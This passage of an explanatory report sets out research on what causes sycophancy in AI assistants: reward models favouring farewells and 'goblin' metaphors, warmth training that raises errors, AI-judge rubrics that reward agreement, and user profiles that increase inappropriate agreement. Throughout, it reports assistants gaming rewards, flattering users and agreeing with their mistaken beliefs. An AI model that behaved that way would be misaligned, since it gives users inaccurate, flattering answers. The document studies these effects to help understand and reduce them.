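*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a smaller, clearer case of user feedback going wrong, in which an assistant was trained to earn "love" reactions from its users. Before this training, 0.72% of messages contained "bye". The share rose to 2% in a moderately optimised version and 2.8% in an aggressively optimised one. Users often gave a "love" reaction at the end of a conversation, so the reward model learned to associate farewells with these reactions. The aggressively optimised version sometimes said goodbye when the user had typed only "ok" or gibberish.

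Users were presumably grateful for the help they had received, and the farewell happened to be in the message they reacted to, so the assistant could learn to say "bye" even if nobody liked the word. Unlike OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, this one compares different strengths of optimisation, and the habit grows as the optimisation gets stronger. The researchers added the "love" reward to a helpfulness reward, so an endearing phrase could make up for an unhelpful reply. They suggest requiring a high helpfulness score first to prevent this.

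In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced another unwanted habit to a reward, in more detail than before. Its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When the habit grew again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that it was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

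OpenAI then compared answers to the same task that did and didn't mention these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it comes from the reward's scores. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the reward was based on human judgements or an AI judge, so the case shows that a reward can favour such mentions but isn't evidence about raters.

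The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also rose, by nearly the same proportion, in test answers written without them. OpenAI suggests that the habit spread further when it trained later models to imitate answers from its existing models. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it was more prone to mentioning goblins than GPT-5.4, and a search of the example answers used to train it found many that mentioned them. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had to instruct the model to avoid goblins.

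Sycophancy could spread in the same way. If one model learns to praise every question and its answers are used as training examples for a second model, the second model may praise questions too, whatever its own raters prefer.

### What a model brings to preference training

Some sycophancy must come from the original training text and the example answers, since Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning and Yao and colleagues found it in base models. Neither finding shows how much would remain if the later rewards discouraged it.

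The starting model also affects the reward model built from it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten public reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

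To interpret the scores, the team used published lists of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). As answers to what the best thing ever is, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-ranked answers included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

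These public models differed in both training data and starting point, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, using the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings. The gap between the two models' values was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With comparisons from another collection, the gap became small only after about 100,000 comparisons. Even after that many, reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others.

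A pair of reward models built by other researchers still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

Christian and colleagues found the same differences in the language models before any reward training. The RLHF optimisation formula can be inverted to calculate the reward that would turn one model into another from the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. They calculated this reward for Gemma and Llama, giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama scored "freedom" above "love".

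The results are direct evidence that identical labels can produce reward models with different values. They concern one-word answers about freedom and love, and the study didn't measure sycophancy. The nearest evidence on sycophancy comes from Fein and colleagues, whose three Skywork reward models had the same reward training but agreed with mistaken users at different rates. An accurate audit of labels can therefore fail to predict which answers a particular reward model will score highly, especially when the dataset is small.

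### Training an assistant to be warm

Developers may also make an assistant more agreeable by giving it a friendlier manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, using no preference labels or reward.

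The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and disinformation. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.43-point average.

When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Sycophancy can't explain all of this increase, because warmth also raised errors by about 7 points when there was no false belief to agree with. Subtracting those leaves only about 4 points specific to cases where the user stated a false belief.

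To rule out damage from the training process itself, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and test. The warm models, except for the smallest, also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. The most likely cause of the increase is therefore warmth, or something that came with it in the rewritten text.

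Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might connect warmth with inaccuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model could learn this from their writing. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because all five models were finished assistants that could have learned the connection at any earlier stage.

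The result suggests that mild preferences could do harm indirectly. In the ELEPHANT comparison, raters somewhat favoured answers that validated the user's feelings, but not ones that accepted a doubtful premise. If training on such labels makes an assistant warmer, and a warmer assistant makes more errors, raters could make the assistant less accurate without rewarding inaccuracy. Nobody has tested this full sequence. The accuracy tests also mostly used factual questions with emotional remarks attached, which may be uncommon in real use.

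### AI judges and their instructions

When an assistant learns from an AI judge, the judge's instructions can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which they trained a small Llama model under pairs of grading instructions. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric, a set of grading criteria, for each of 20 values, and did not mention sycophancy in the request.

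Several of the rubrics had the judge reward agreement anyway. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who asked for social harmony probably wouldn't expect that, but could find it by reading the rubric, which is much easier than finding a bias in thousands of labels.

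Models trained on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of their answers, compared with 36.93% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. Dropping a value from the rubric would reduce inappropriate agreement by less than this difference, because a model trained with a neutral judge still agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, about 2 points less than the models trained to emphasise the values. Supportiveness had the largest effect, with a gap of almost 6 points between its two rubrics.

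The 20 values also came from a deliberate search through a list of 3,602. When the researchers tried 20 values chosen at random, some of the rubrics increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often developers' rubrics do this.

### User profiles and earlier conversations

An assistant can also become more agreeable after training if it receives information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement. Each message belonged to an invented person. In one condition, the model first read a paragraph describing that person, much as a commercial assistant might read a stored profile.

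Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 14 models and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Each model's parameters were the same with and without the profile, so the increase must come from the added input. Earlier training may still have taught the models to respond to profiles this way.

A profile of the wrong person made little difference. On its own, about 32,000 tokens of earlier chat with an invented person, sometimes mixed with technical questions, raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when someone else wrote the message. The same amount of chat about science, mathematics and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. When this technical chat came between the right profile and the message, the profile added only 3.87 points.

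These results are relevant to the GPT-4o episode because the April update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This may be compatible with the experiment's results, since the experiment gave each model a profile that matched the message, whereas real memories can be sparse or irrelevant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their study as a stress test and warn against reading its figures as rates for deployed assistants.

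### Why these effects can't be ranked

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Comparison | Outcome | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | Rubrics for 20 selected values | Rubrics for the opposite values | Inappropriate agreement, one model | 2.95 points |
| Warmth | Training on warmer replies | The original models | Errors when the user is wrong, five models | 11 points |
| Personalisation | A matching profile before the message | No profile | Inappropriate agreement, 14 models | 6.97 points |

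The profile's measured effect was more than twice that of the judges' rubrics, but this ratio depends on the size of each intervention, which the researchers chose. The effect of the rubrics was still growing when training stopped, and the effect of a profile fell when other text followed it. The ratio also depends on which models are compared. For Claude 4.6 Opus, the profile's effect was a tenth of the rubrics' effect on the small Llama model. The warmth experiment counted wrong answers, which isn't the same as counting inappropriate agreement.

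Even a perfect experiment on a single assistant might not yield shares that add up. Suppose an assistant would wrongly agree 10% of the time, a biased reward triples the odds of agreement, and a user profile triples them again. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3 with either cause alone, and 1 to 1 with both:

| Biased reward | User profile | Wrong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 25% |
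| No | Yes | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

Each cause alone raises agreement by 15 points, but together they raise it by 40. Removing either one from an assistant that has both lowers agreement by 25 points, and these two reductions add up to 50, more than the total increase. There is therefore no single answer to what share of the 40 points is due to the reward, but a developer could still usefully ask how far agreement would fall without the reward.

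The causes may also influence one another. Raters' preference for warmth could lead a developer to train a warmer assistant, whose answers the next assistant is then trained to imitate. Treating rater preferences, warmth training and imitation as separate contributions would then count the same influence more than once.

### What developers disclose

Public datasets can't substitute for a developer's private data, which may differ in its prompts, candidate answers, raters and instructions, and in what the developer filters out before training. The preference for agreement varies even among public datasets, so there is little reason to expect a developer's private data to match any particular one.

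An outsider who had the labels would still need to know how the developer used them. OpenAI trains on several rewards at once, and the balance between them seems to have mattered in April 2025. Christian also found that different starting models can learn different values from the same labels.

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update are unusually informative about the training process and the decision to release, but they contain very little about raters. OpenAI says that people wrote some of the example answers, but not who they were or what instructions they had. It also doesn't say how many comparisons it uses, or how much of its primary reward depends on human judgement. The Model Spec states what OpenAI wants from its models and explicitly discourages sycophancy, but it isn't the set of instructions that raters receive, so readers can't tell from it whether raters were told to rate flattering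 answers lower.

The more detailed disclosures, OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, date from 2022. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model partly on HH-RLHF, so it is one of the few commercial assistants for which outsiders can read some of the preference labels used in training. Ibrahim and colleagues write that post-training practices for commercial models generally "vary and remain opaque".

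Developers have been somewhat more open about how their assistants behave. In 2026 Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Only Anthropic has all the conversations behind those figures. The figures show subjects where the behaviour is common, but not whether it came from a reward, a rater or an instruction.
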